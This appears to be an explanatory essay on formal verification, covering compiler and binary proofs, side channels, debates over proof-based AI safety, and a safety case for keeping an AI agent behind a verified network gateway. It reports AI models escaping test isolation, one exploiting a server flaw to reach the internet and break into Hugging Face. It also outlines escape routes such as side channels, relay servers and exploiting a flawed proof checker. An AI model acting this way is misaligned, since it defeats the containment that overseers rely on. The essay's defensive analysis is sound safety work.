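Every other compiler tested had bugs in the stages that rearrange and optimise a program, but CompCert had none there. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found no wrong-code bugs in its newest development version. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to some of the front-end code that had failed.

### What a proof about machine code removes

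A proof can also cover the compiled program directly, as it does for seL4 on some processors. According to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), this removes the risk that the compiler contains a bug or a backdoor, and the risk that its developers interpret the rules of C differently from the people who wrote seL4. Such a proof would fail if a compiler had inserted Ken Thompson's hidden password, because the password would be in the compiled program that the proof covers.

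Machine code is also easier to model than C in some ways. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) argues that verifying machine code leaves less to trust, and that the same model works for programs in any language. The disadvantage is that the proofs are longer.

AI has made long proofs much less of an obstacle. In October, Anthropic announced a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project at a billion lines of Rocq.

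According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB. They establish only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could meet that specification and still return the wrong answer.

The proofs also apply to a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version of the standard C library. Leip and colleagues therefore built a model for x86, which is harder. The simpler C library on RISC-V compares two pieces of text in 14 instructions, while the version their x86 test program used takes 316.

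Their first proof covers a complete run of a small program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. It assumes a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. It doesn't rule out a crash during start-up. Researchers have separately produced a machine-checked proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a low-level model of RISC-V hardware. Similar work could eventually replace some of the assumptions about the operating system with proofs.

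A program can meet its specification and still leak secrets through a side channel, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It accepts only the correct password, as its specification requires. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess if the first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one, with at most 208 different guesses (8 × 26) instead of about 209 billion (26⁸).

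The author can add a requirement that neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the password. This is best proved about machine code, because a compiler may rearrange the source. The proof still assumes that nothing else affects the timing, and whether that is true depends on the processor's internal design.

Hardware can also fail to do what the model describes. If a fault flips one bit in memory, a bank's withdrawal limit of 500 can become 33,268, and the verified program will enforce the wrong limit. Engineers reduce this risk with memory that detects and corrects errors. They judge how well it works from measured failure rates, because a proof about the program cannot establish how often a memory chip fails.

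All of these results could be called "formally verified". Keles is optimistic about verification but has little confidence in that label, because people use it for many different things. In October 2025, two companies announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug in the system became known, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts.

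### Can proofs make an AI system safe?

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems as well as to secure ordinary software. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI, because even a highly intelligent system cannot prove something false. People could therefore require an AI system they do not understand to prove that each action it recommends is safe. This argument depends on a sound checker, because an AI system may still get a flawed checker to accept a proof of something false, as the Collatz disproof showed.

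In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts, which *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk critical of the idea, also lists:

- **A world model** describes how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI system meets the specification, according to the world model.

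The processor model in the Signal proof is a very small world model, and Guaranteed Safe AI would need far larger ones. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), from the British government research funder ARIA, argues that testing will not be reliable enough for AI systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience. It predicts that people will eventually be able to model the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on, in a form that humans can audit.

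Andrew Dickson considers strong guarantees of this kind out of reach in the near term (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024). His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

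Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

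A perfect proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine on its owner's desk matches the one in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of finding out whether the system matches. Dickson concludes that guaranteeing a match would require continuous physical inspection.

Critics of Dickson's article say it attacks stronger claims than many supporters make. One commenter agrees with much of what Dickson says about Tegmark and Omohundro but objects that the article leaves out narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson also says supporters want guarantees, not estimates, yet a passage Dickson quotes from the 2024 proposal requires only that the risk stay below "a conservatively specified bound".

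Steve Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed to calculate which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper, a simple trusted program, would block all others. More generally, an AI system would have to submit a proof that each design or action meets a specification, and the gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing it. Omohundro also argues that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify, and that every branch of engineering already has models that make a complicated world manageable.

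Limiting the machine to a list of permitted sequences makes the problem much easier because it changes what the proof establishes. Engineers might well prove that the machine makes only sequences on the list, since that is a claim about software and electronics. The board would still need laboratory evidence that every sequence on the list is harmless, because that is a claim about biology. It would also have to consider whether someone could join several permitted sequences into a dangerous one.

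Software raises a similar difficulty. Another commenter, who favours programs that come with proofs, pointed out that a developer can prove what a program does but not that it will never harm any other system. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. To rule that out, the developer would need a model of every server the program might contact.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects more generally that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Omohundro answers that, although verification does not make safety easy, a complex system without a proof probably has flaws, and powerful AI systems will find them.

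Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, has a more limited aim and does not try to prove that an AI system itself is safe. Dougherty argues that a proof can close the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. Proofs are therefore one layer of defence among several, even if an individual component has no flaws. Dougherty regards proving the safety of large models themselves as hopeless. In one study of very small language models, the resources needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much.

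Proofs can instead secure the software around an AI system. Dougherty wants to verify widely used programs such as SSH, which people use to control computers remotely, so that an AI system has fewer ways to break into them. An AI system could also run in a sealed environment and affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a human-approved specification. Dougherty concedes that a sufficiently powerful system could probably escape, for example through a side channel. The plan assumes that AI systems will become superhuman at writing proofs before they become capable of escaping.

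Developments since then favour Dougherty's narrower programme. In 2025 Omohundro expected AI to make theorem proving and verified software widely available, and the proofs of 2026 suggest this is happening. But the projects on Signal, the open-source libraries and x86 all concern software, and their models describe processors, which follow published rules. None models a human body or a society. Dickson had expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models of the physical world, and these projects are consistent with that.

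### How a proof fits into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A proof can support one claim in that argument. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that remain, one between the written requirements and what people want, and another between the model and the real world.

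For a narrow enough claim, both gaps can close. The team's example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last eight bits of the sum. There are 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the requirement is exact, so a proof settles whether the circuit's logic is right, though not how fast the circuit is or whether it works when hot. The team argues that in an open and changing environment, nobody can generally certify that either gap has closed.

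Consider a company that wants to test an AI agent without letting it reach the internet. All its requests go through a gateway, a small program that forwards only requests to approved servers. The company has a machine-checked proof about the gateway's machine code. The safety case needs at least the following claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway forwards requests only to approved servers | The proof, rechecked with several kernels | A soundness bug that the proof exploits, or a weak specification |
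| The approved servers do not pass requests on | Security tests of those servers | A flaw that lets the agent use one as a relay |
| All traffic goes through the gateway | Network inspection and attempts to get around it | A second connection or a wrong setting |
| The gateway in use is the one in the proof | A comparison of the two files | An update that nobody verified |
| The hardware behaves as the model describes | Manufacturers' tests and measured failure rates | A memory fault or an undocumented processor bug |
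| The agent cannot get information out in other ways | Side-channel tests and limits on what staff may copy | A timing signal, or a person who passes on a message |

The proof is the main evidence for only the first claim. Krentsel and colleagues describe incidents that resemble two of the other failures. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to be isolated found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to its test environment. It used the flaw to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. In three of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models reached the internet because a partner had misconfigured the environment. A correct proof about a gateway would not have prevented either incident if the agent could go through a flawed server or around the gateway.

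Suppose the proof has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and there is a 1% chance that the network has another way out. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one of these problems is about 1.0001%. Checking the proof with more kernels could remove only 0.0001 percentage points of that risk, while a thorough inspection of the network could remove nearly all the rest. More kernels might help more than inspecting the network if the proof was written by an AI system that had learned to exploit the checker, because one in a million would then be far too optimistic.

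The company also has to keep the argument up to date. Krentsel and colleagues recommend recording who is responsible for each assumption, how far the approval extends, and which events would invalidate it. For the gateway, those events would include a software update, a new approved server and a newly reported kernel bug. The theorem about the old gateway would remain true after an update, but it would no longer be evidence about the program in use. The company would need to get the new version proved correct or stop relying on that claim.

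The team also suggests monitoring the assumptions while the system runs. A separate device could shut down the test if it detects traffic that has not passed through the gateway. That device should get its information independently of the gateway, because a monitor built from the same incomplete description of the network could miss the same connection.
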